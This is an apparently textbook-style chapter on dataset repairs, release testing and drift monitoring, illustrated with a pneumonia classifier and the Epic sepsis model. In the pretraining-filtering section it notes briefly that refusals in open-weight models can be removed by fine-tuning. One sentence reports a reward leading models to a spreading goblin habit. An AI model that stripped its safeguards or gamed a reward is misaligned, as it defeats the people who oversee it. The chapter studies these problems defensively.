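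Subsampling and reweighting behave differently in long training runs, even though they seem equivalent in theory. Without early stopping or strong penalties, reweighting subgroups lost 12 points and subsampling only 1.5. Once a network has memorised 25 images of camels on grass, it gains little from training on them 19 times as often. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a theoretical reason why discarding data can help. For a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible gap, the rare examples at the edges of the data strongly affect worst-group accuracy. A large subgroup has more of these examples than a small one, and subsampling evens out the numbers.

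#### When balance makes no difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether equal numbers are the right target. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, they fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size and raised one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data had included none from that source. Neither a subgroup's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it predicted whether its share of the fine-tuning data would matter.

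The better predictor was how differently the model already represented the two subgroups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the subgroups in the probability of any set of internal representations, comparing only examples with the same label. Alloula and colleagues prove that if two models differ only in a final layer trained on different mixes, then

$$|\text{Acc}'(a) - \text{Acc}''(a)| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

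where $\text{Acc}'(a)$ and $\text{Acc}''(a)$ are the two models' accuracies on subgroup $a$, and $\text{Acc}'$ and $\text{Acc}''$ are their overall accuracies. If the model represents men and women almost identically, $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and changing the mix can hardly affect either. In two large radiology models, balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

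A developer can compute this separation before paying for new data. But the experiments varied how common each subgroup was without deliberately linking subgroups to the label. So they do not show that pneumonia can safely be far more common on one scanner than on another, which requirement D3 forbids.

### When nobody has labelled the subgroups

Without subgroup labels, a developer can still balance the classes. In the comparison above, reweighting the classes raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%, but subsampling them lowered it to 69.6%. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, explain when each method fails. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, and only 184 landbirds appear on water. Subsampling the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of those 184, shrinking an already small subgroup.

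Reweighting classes has the opposite weakness. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy first rose and then collapsed as training went on, probably because the network memorised the few examples it was repeatedly trained on. LaBonte and colleagues suggest removing part of the larger class and reweighting what remains. This combination did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not on CelebA.

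Another approach is to guess which examples contradict the shortcut. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, treats its mistakes as mostly counterexamples, and trains again with those examples repeated. It averaged 74.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, barely better than ordinary training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a different signal to find the counterexamples and reports a larger gain, from 57.3% to 80.8%, but only on Waterbirds and with one random seed. The method flagged about twice as many images as it should have, but giving ordinary images extra weight did little harm.

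Guessing this way can conflict with the search for wrong labels. Confident learning flagged the camel on grass as a probable labelling error, but Just Train Twice would flag it as a valuable counterexample. The model's error alone isn't enough to tell which it is, so a person also needs to check the examples this method flags.

Labeling the subgroups in only a small held-out set takes less work. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on held-out examples with equal numbers from each subgroup. Puzzlingly, later studies reported gains even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data.

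Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why the method works. They first suspected a side effect of how networks compress their training examples, but their measurements did not support this. They then varied the balance of the training set and the held-out set separately, keeping the amount of data in each stage fixed. Retraining the last layer helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The method saves labels and computing time, but it still depends on better-balanced held-out data. It also requires the earlier layers to have learned the useful feature, because a new last layer can only reuse what they provide.

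### Adding data

Subsampling removes a correlation by discarding examples from the majority. A developer who can collect data may instead add the missing combinations. The photographs would need 900 more counterexamples for perfect balance, but by the earlier calculation, 56 were enough to make the background a worse predictor than the animal's shape. Such targeted collection works best when someone knows which combination is missing.

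Adding whatever data is available is riskier. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from one source, then from two, and tested both sets of classifiers on images from both sources. Four datasets and nine labels gave 108 combinations. In 43% of them, adding the second source lowered worst-group accuracy, even though the test included images from that source. When they kept the total number of images fixed, the share rose to 51%.

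The cause was usually the hospital shortcut. It raises accuracy on diseased patients from the hospital where the disease is more common and on healthy patients from the other, and lowers it on everyone else. Of the 47 combinations that got worse, 37 showed this pattern. Adding the second source nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, which are fairly easy to see on an X-ray, but many scores fell sharply for pneumonia, which is harder to see. Equalising the disease rates often helped, but sometimes the balanced model did worse than a model trained on one or both sources without balancing.

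#### Altered copies and synthetic counterexamples

Augmentation can stop an irrelevant feature such as brightness from predicting the class, by varying it at random in copies of the examples. The developer has to know that the feature is irrelevant. Random colour changes are harmless when the task is to tell cows from camels, but they could erase the redness a dermatologist looks for.

Generative models allow larger alterations, such as moving a camel from sand to grass. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered videos used to train robots from recorded demonstrations. They started with 200 real episodes, all with nearly the same surroundings, and generated versions with new backgrounds and lighting. They used the outlines in the original video to preserve the robot's movements. They then trained a robot control model on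 different proportions of real and synthetic episodes.

They compared each model's predicted movements on held-out video with the robot's real movements. The robustness score below rises as errors in unfamiliar surroundings fall, and drops if errors in familiar surroundings grow. The model trained on real data alone has a score of 0.

| Real to synthetic episodes | Error, unfamiliar surroundings | Error, familiar surroundings | Robustness score |
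|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.0700 | 0.0021 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 56.37 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | 60.29 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 | 36.56 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 | 53.91 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 | 41.54 |

The first synthetic episodes helped greatly in unfamiliar surroundings, but adding more had no benefit or did harm. Errors in familiar surroundings were higher with every mixture. Tong and colleagues link the sudden drop at 1 to 3 to a loss of coherence in the combined data, which they could measure before training. But the table gives one score per mixture and no spread between seeds, and performance partly recovered at 1 to 4, so a bad training run could also explain the drop.

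In tests on a real robot with a new background, success at picking up a toy rose from 5% to 85%, and success at folding clothes from 10% to 85%. Success in familiar surroundings also improved, although the errors on video had suggested that it would get worse. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so small differences mean little, but the gains with a new background are large.

Tong and colleagues warn that flaws in generated video can introduce new false correlations. The same can happen with the animal photographs. Suppose a developer uses a generator only to make camels on grass and cows on sand. Generated images often carry faint traces of the software, and a network could learn to label the animal by its background when the traces are absent and to reverse the rule when they are present. It would get every synthetic counterexample right and still call a real camel on grass a cow. Passing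 some ordinary photographs through the same generator would make the traces useless as a cue. The developer should also test on real counterexamples, because synthetic ones would not reveal the fault.

### Filtering what a language model reads

A language model's pretraining data may contain material the developer does not want the model to learn. Pretraining corpora are so large that developers have to filter them with classifiers, and even a good classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of a corpus of 500 million documents is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It removes 475,000 dangerous documents and about five million harmless ones, and misses 25,000 dangerous ones. The harmless documents it removes are only about 1% of the corpus, but they will cluster in subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as ordinary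 biology.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies filtering to models whose weights anyone can download. Training such models to refuse harmful requests protects them poorly, because users can remove the refusals with more fine-tuning. The researchers instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The filtered models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in for much longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. However, the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in their prompt, for example through a search tool. Anyone with enough of the missing text and computing power can also train the knowledge back in.

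Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, because a long page on farming may contain only one dangerous paragraph. In 2026, Rathi and Radford tested filtering individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A developer can leave the flagged tokens out of the loss, so that the model never learns to predict them, and still train on the rest of the page. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities, and filtering worked better in larger models. The earlier experiment on toxic outputs is consistent with these results.

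#### Reasons to keep unpleasant text

Removing all toxic text from training data may be a mistake. In 2025, Kenneth Li and colleagues pretrained small language models on mixtures with different shares of toxic text. Models trained on some toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly in their internal activity. The researchers could then suppress toxic output while these models were running, with less damage to general ability than in models trained on clean text.

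This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance* because the two concern different situations. A company that runs its own model can apply the suppression to every answer, so it benefits from a model that recognises toxicity clearly. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch the suppression off, and in that case the filtered model is safer. The kind of content also matters, because a model has to recognise insults to moderate a forum, but few users need information on making a pathogen more dangerous. Adding documents can also change what a model learns, as the experiment with documents about well-behaved AI showed.

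Filters can remove some people's writing along with the unwanted text. Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a large web corpus, in 2021 and found that its list of forbidden words had removed text in African American English and Hispanic-aligned English at much higher rates than text in white-aligned English. Filters that score a page by its resemblance to books or Wikipedia can also disproportionately remove dialects that rarely appear in those sources. Suppose a dialect makes up 2% of a corpus, and a filter removes 40% of it but only 5% of everything else. The dialect's share falls to about 1.3%, so it will be less common in the training data than in the text the model later processes. A developer can detect this by measuring the removal rate for each dialect before training.

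### Adversarial training and the limits of changing data

Deliberate attacks are the clearest case where a better dataset is not enough. Adversarial training changes the procedure so that the model learns from attacks on itself:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The formula resembles group DRO, but here the worst case is the most damaging small disturbance $\delta_i$ to each image. Because that disturbance depends on the current weights, the training program has to search for it again after every update. If the search takes ten steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. A fixed dataset can't replace this search, because its disturbances were computed against a different set of weights.

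Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*, show how far a fixed dataset can go. They entered a competition in which contestants could change the training images but not the model or its loss function. They first trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and computed attacks against it. They then used the attacked images as ordinary training data for a new network. These are one network's accuracies after training on 50,000 images of a single kind:

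| Training images | Clean test images | Corrupted test images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 63.5% | 37.2% |
| With random (Gaussian) noise | 93.9% | 69.7% | 64.3% |
| With attacks found in one step | 38.9% | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| With attacks found in 20 steps | 73.0% | 44.1% | 78.6% |

Training on images altered by 20-step attacks more than doubled accuracy on attacked images, but lowered it by 26 points on clean images and 19 points on corrupted ones. Training on one-step attacks lowered accuracy on all three. Training on images with random noise gave the best average accuracy. The final entry was trained on a mix of several kinds of image and placed eighth out of 3,691 teams.

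The attacked test images were also fixed in advance, so 78.6% does not measure the network's accuracy against a direct attacker, who could run a new search on the new weights. Liu and colleagues did not compare their dataset with adversarial training, which the competition rules excluded, so their results cannot show how much the restriction reduced accuracy. The need to search again after each update is the stronger reason to change the training procedure.

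Changing the training method can also help more than changing the data when the dataset already contains the right examples but training fails to use them, as with the blond men in CelebA. Data matters more when those examples are missing. For instance, replacing some of CLIP's training photographs with drawings taught it more about drawings than almost any change to the training method could have.

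### Repairs for the hospital classifier

The company first has two radiologists re-read the images from the hospital that used the broad definition and correct the labels. This must happen before any reweighting, because wrong labels keep a subgroup's loss high, and group DRO would then give the most weight to the hospital with the worst labels. The corrections also change the pneumonia rates, so the company recalculates them.

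Suppose the portable machine is still at 24%, with 720 pneumonia cases among 3,000 images. D3 allows 12% if the overall rate stays at 10%. The company has three ways to get there:

| Remedy | What it takes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | Discard 410 of the 720 pneumonia images | May violate D2, which requires 2,000 pneumonia images per scanner type |
| Reweighting | Count each pneumonia image as about 0.43 of an image | The effect may fade if training runs too long |
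| Targeted collection | Add 3,000 images without pneumonia from the same machine | Slow, and the hospital may not have them |

The company chooses reweighting and stops training when sensitivity on its worst scanner type is highest, with specificity held at 80%. It also asks the hospital for more portable images of patients without pneumonia, and can relax the weights as these images arrive. It rewrites D3 to refer to weighted shares, since the raw counts still break the rule. It decides against group DRO for all 96 combinations of hospital, scanner type and label, because the smallest would have so few patients that the worst loss would often be due to chance.

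Reweighting is less useful for the pacemakers. Suppose 400 training images show a pacemaker, and only 12 of those patients have pneumonia. If the 12 images were counted several times, the network would probably memorise them. Adding 31 pneumonia cases would raise the rate to 10%, but 43 patients are still too few to show how varied pneumonia looks beside a pacemaker. The company therefore asks its hospitals for several hundred more X-rays showing pacemakers, with and without pneumonia. Pasting artificial pacemakers into existing images would be quicker, but the company would have to do this for both healthy and diseased chests, and could not use the results as test images.

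It leaves out adversarial training because its specification lists no deliberate attacks and the training would probably reduce accuracy for ordinary patients. That decision would change if hospitals began to accept images from outside sources that might tamper with them.

To compare these repairs, the company trains each version with several of the 12 training hospitals held out in turn and scores it on the held-out hospitals. It does not use the ten test hospitals for this comparison, because choosing the version that happens to score best on them would make the final test results too high.

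## Release tests and monitoring in production

The company with the pneumonia classifier has chosen a repaired version using only data from its 12 training hospitals. It now needs a rule for deciding whether to release that version to customers. A release gate is a test with a passing threshold, and a version that fails is not released. The company sets the threshold before running the test, because a team that sees 89% after months of work can easily persuade itself that 89% is enough.

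The release gate applies the specification's thresholds to images from the ten test hospitals. It checks each scanner type separately, because the average could pass even if the model performs poorly on one type.

Once a version is in service, the company also compares each new candidate with it on the same patients. Suppose the current version detects 465 of 500 pneumonia cases from one scanner type and the candidate detects 468. The candidate detects 18 cases that the current version misses, but misses 15 that the current version detects. The net gain of 3 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{18+15} \approx 5.7$, so the test can't show which version is better. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −1.7 to +2.9 percentage points, so the candidate passes if the company had set 2 points as the largest acceptable loss. The company should still check whether the 15 newly missed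 cases have something in common.

Reusing the test hospitals weakens the gate. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing for one scanner type. If the company tried 20 such versions and their results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. The company therefore limits the number of attempts and recruits new test hospitals from time to time. It also scores the current version on each new test set, because otherwise a new version could seem better just because the test set was easier.

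For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in use. Many of them kept adding failures from live use to their test sets. At one company, three people met every week to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected more data similar to those cases. Several organisations released new models in stages, first to test systems and then to growing groups of customers. Retraining ran automatically, but engineers reviewed the results and approved each stage.

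### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. The model caught only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning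 is meant to help.

Much of the gap came from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. But the Michigan definition is more useful for an early warning system, because clinicians don't need an alert about a patient they are already treating.

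A second Michigan study suggests that the model relied partly on a shortcut. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time across predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% with only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' suspicions, much as a chest drain on an X-ray reveals an existing diagnosis.

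Results from one health system are limited evidence of how a product used nationally performs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 elsewhere.

#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model. It used a different type of model and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and it was trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with the old version running silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

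False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of patients with alerts had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or raise many more alarms. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

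The alerts were already live, which could have inflated the results. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so the effect was probably small. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still using the old one.

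Running a model silently before release keeps its alerts from affecting the labels. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained the new version on its own patients and ran it for nearly six months in 2024 without showing staff the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Most visits were by emergency patients who went home, and very few of them had sepsis, so the overall figure includes many easy comparisons. Pooling two hospitals had inflated the pneumonia results in the same way. The overall AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three accepted definitions of sepsis, so a release test needs a specified definition as well as a threshold.

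### Tracing a failure to a change in the data

Suppose release 7 of the pneumonia classifier detects 88% of cases on portable machines, where release 6 detected 93%. The company changed both the data and the code between the two. To find the cause, it needs records from the time of each release:

- a fingerprint of the dataset, which is a short code computed from every image and label, so that any change to them produces a different code
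- the history of each image, including its hospital, its scanner, every label it has had and every program that altered it
- the version of the code, the settings, the random seeds and the starting model
- the test results, and who approved the release
- the version that produced each result in service

The first three let the company rebuild either release and combine the code from one with the data from the other. If release 6's code with release 7's data gives 88%, and release 7's code with release 6's data gives 93%, the data change is responsible. The company should repeat each run with several seeds, since one bad run could produce the same pattern.

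The company can then narrow down the change. If release 7 added 16 batches of images, the company retrains with half of them, keeps whichever half contains the fault, and halves again. Four rounds are enough to find one faulty batch. This fails if two batches are each enough to cause the fault, as with the near-identical photographs A and B. Once the company knows the cause, it can use the last record to find which patients' images a radiologist should read again.

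### Measuring drift

Drift is distribution shift that develops after release. Companies often measure it with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of each category in a reference dataset with the shares in recent data:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{r} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here $q_j$ is category $j$'s share of the reference data, $p_j$ is its share of the recent data, and $r$ is the number of categories. The index is 0 when the shares are identical and increases as they differ more.

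Suppose 70% of the classifier's reference images came from fixed machines and 30% from portable ones, and a customer now sends equal numbers of each. The fixed machines contribute $(0.5-0.7)\ln(0.5/0.7) \approx 0.067$ and the portable ones $(0.5-0.3)\ln(0.5/0.3) \approx 0.102$, for a total of about 0.17.

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a significant one. Conventions differ, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, puts the upper limit at 0.2. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these limits have no statistical basis, because how far the index varies by chance depends on the sample sizes and the number of categories. If the reference has $n$ examples, the recent data has $m$, and nothing has changed, then

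$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom. With two categories, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

With 20,000 reference images, a PSI of 0.17 from a clinic's 20 X-rays gives a test statistic of about 3.4, so the change could be chance. The same PSI from 200 X-rays gives about 34, and the change is almost certainly real. But with a large sample, even trivial changes become statistically significant. If the share of X-rays from fixed machines rises from 70% to 71.3% in 10,000 recent images, the statistic is 5.4, although the PSI is only 0.0008. The company therefore still has to judge whether a change detected by the test matters.

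The index has two other weaknesses. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that it becomes infinite if a category is missing from one dataset. A scanner from a new maker would cause this, though the company's software should refuse those images. For a continuous quantity such as brightness, the team must first divide the values into bands, and the result depends on where it puts the boundaries.

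#### Drift and accuracy

A change in the inputs does not always make a model less accurate. If the classifier detects 94% of pneumonia cases on fixed machines and 92% on portable ones, the change from a 70/30 mix of fixed and portable scans to a 50/50 mix lowers its overall sensitivity from 93.4% to 93.0%, assuming pneumonia cases follow the same mix. Both scanner types still meet the specification.

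Accuracy can also fall without any change in the measured inputs. If a manufacturer updates its image processing without renaming the scanner, the PSI for scanner type stays at 0 even if the classifier starts to miss cases. A PSI for brightness might reveal the update. But if a hospital adopts a broader definition of pneumonia, the images don't change, and only new labels can show that the classifier's outputs no longer match the doctors' diagnoses.

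The company can also monitor the share of images that the classifier flags, which requires no labels. If 10% of images show pneumonia, a classifier with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 80% flags about 27% of them all. If the pneumonia rate doubled in an outbreak, the share would rise to about 35% without any fault in the classifier, so an unusual share is only a reason to investigate.

AUC can also miss a problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but more patients pass a fixed alert threshold. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports a similar pattern at one of two hospitals, where false alarms from models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury increased over several years although AUC and the rate of each condition stayed about the same.

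The people who receive a model's alerts are sometimes the first to notice a problem. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said they were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

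#### Waiting for labels

Teams can't monitor accuracy directly until they have labels. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that feedback took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. Another engineer's company hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day.

Even without a delay, rare cases accumulate slowly. Suppose sensitivity on portable machines drops to 85%, and a hospital images 30 pneumonia patients a month on them. Using the confidence interval in the specification, the company needs about 140 patients to establish that sensitivity is below 90%, which takes nearly five months. Pooling data from ten such hospitals would cut this to about two weeks if they all had the fault, but averaging would hide a fault at only one of them.

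### Alarms and retraining in practice

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, of whom 77% said they monitored their deployed models. They cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production had no monitoring. Both results can be true because the first is a share of practitioners and the second is a share of models. About 40% of the 91 said that finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week.

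Respondents complained about having to set up monitoring, choose thresholds and deal with false alarms. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Shankar and colleagues, describes engineers who got so many alerts that they silenced them, at the risk of missing real failures. One company had built a tool to find the alerts that its engineers often ignored.

Many of the engineers responded to drift simply by retraining on a schedule. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) proposes a statistical test that triggers retraining only when forecasts deteriorate. The paper tested this on a delivery platform's demand forecasts, which can be checked against actual demand once the day is over. This makes the approach easier to use there than in a hospital. Whether retraining is scheduled or triggered by a test, the new model needs to pass the release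 gate again, since the new data may contain the fault that set off the alarm.

### When a model's output becomes training data

Retraining can also feed a model's mistakes back into it. Suppose radiologists read the flagged X-rays carefully but rush through the others and miss half of the pneumonia cases among them. If the classifier flags 800 of 1,000 pneumonia cases, the radiologists find 100 of the remaining 200. The hospital's records then contain 900 cases, and the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 89% when it is 80%. The 100 missed cases enter the next training set with the label "none", and all are of a kind the classifier already misses. To detect this, the company can have another radiologist read a random sample of images without seeing the flags.

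Language models have a similar problem because so much new text on the web comes from other language models. A reward first led OpenAI's models to mention goblins, and the habit spread when the company reused a model's answers as training examples.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, an effect they call model collapse. Early on, a model loses rare material, though its overall performance may seem to improve. Later it confuses concepts, and its output becomes much less varied. One language model produced a list of jackrabbits in response to a prompt about church architecture after nine generations of training on its own output.

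Sampling loses rare material first. If a topic makes up a share $p$ of a model's output, the chance that a sample of $n$ documents misses it is $(1-p)^n$. A topic that makes up one document in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000 documents. A model trained only on a sample without the topic can't learn it or pass it on to later models.

#### Replacing data or adding to it

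Whether errors keep growing depends on what happens to the old data. Imagine a "model" that only estimates an average. The first generation computes it from $n$ real measurements with variance $\sigma^2$, so its squared error is $\sigma^2/n$ on average. Each later generation uses $n$ artificial measurements drawn around the previous estimate. If these replace the old data, every generation adds a new error of the same size. If they join the old data, generation $i$ moves the estimate by only $1/i$ of its own sampling error. After $t$ generations, the expected squared errors are

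$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 100 generations, the typical error is ten times its original size if the data are replaced, but only about 1.3 times if they accumulate.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that real language and image models also avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data. They argue that this is the realistic case, because new web content adds to the existing web instead of replacing it. This is a good reply to the most alarming predictions, but the calculation above covers only sampling error. If a model consistently gets something wrong, adding its output to the old data still makes that mistake more common in the training set.

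The dispute over training on model output is mainly about unfiltered output. Keeping only generated code that passes its tests adds information that the model's output alone did not contain. Filtering can still reduce variety if the tests favour familiar solutions, so developers should keep the original data and check rare subgroups after each round. Preference training can also make a model's answers less varied, but this is a separate effect that doesn't require training on model output.

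### The whole pipeline

For the pneumonia classifier, the stages fit together like this, with D1 to D6 as the data requirements:

| Stage | Input | Check | Evidence kept | Condition for going on | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Intended use, expected patients and scanners | Doctors review the range of use and thresholds | Signed specification | Doctors accept the error rates | Clinical lead |
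| Collection | Images from training and test hospitals | Counts against D1 to D4 and D6 | Source and history of each image | No unexplained gaps | Data lead |
| Inspection | Collected images and labels | Ranges, patient overlap, wrong labels (D5), weak subgroups | List of faults and decisions | A planned repair for every serious fault | Data lead |
| Repair and training | Inspected training data | Several seeds, scored on held-out training hospitals | Dataset fingerprint, code, settings, seeds | Requirements met, and worst scanner type good enough to test | Model lead |
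| Release test | Chosen version, test hospitals | Threshold for each scanner type, comparison with current version | Result for each patient | Every threshold passed | Test lead |
| Silent run | Live images at a customer | Same thresholds, without showing staff the flags | Scores and later diagnoses | Results consistent with the release test | Customer's radiology lead |
| Service | Live images | Scanner mix, share flagged, readings without the flags | Version and score for each image | Results within tolerance, or suspension | Monitoring lead |
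| Retraining | New images and labels | All checks from collection onwards | Changes since the last version | New version passes the release test | Model lead |

In a small company one person may fill several of these roles, but the test lead should not be the person who trained the model. Someone also has to be responsible for the whole chain, because Gopinath and colleagues found that faults spread when each team was responsible for only its own part.

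#### What it costs

The main resource required is likely to be people's time. D5 requires two radiologists to check every test label. For 2,000 patients with pneumonia and 2,000 without, at two minutes a reading, the checks take about 270 hours before anyone has trained a model. Engineers must then investigate alarms, and radiologists must read samples, for as long as the classifier is in use. This much work makes sense for a diagnostic tool, but a team with a low-risk email filter might reasonably settle for a short specification, a test on its main subgroups and a monthly sample.

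#### Using a model through an interface

A team that can only send inputs to another company's model and read the outputs can't inspect the training data or trace a fault to it, but it can still do most of the testing. The Michigan researchers needed only the sepsis model's scores and their own patients' records to show that the model worked badly for those patients.

A team that uses a provider's model can build a test set from its own cases, set thresholds for its subgroups, and run the test several times if the model's answers vary. It should record the model version with every output, use a fixed version if the provider offers one, and repeat the test before accepting an update. If the provider can change the model without notice, the team should run the test on a schedule and keep a fallback, such as the previous provider or a manual process.

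#### Does the whole pipeline reduce failures?

There is very little direct evidence that complete pipelines of this kind reduce failures. Experiments support some individual steps, such as balancing subgroups or removing particular data, but they don't show what happens when an organisation adopts all the steps together. The sepsis model improved after its developer changed the definition, the type of model and the training data, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered or what better monitoring would have added.

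Surveys can't answer the question either. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, about three-quarters of the people who monitored their models had encountered problems in use, compared with about half of those who didn't. Monitoring may have revealed the problems, or teams with more problems may have had more reason to monitor, but monitoring probably didn't cause them. A better test would introduce the full pipeline at hospitals or companies in random order and use the same independent checks at every site from the start to count the failures that reach users.
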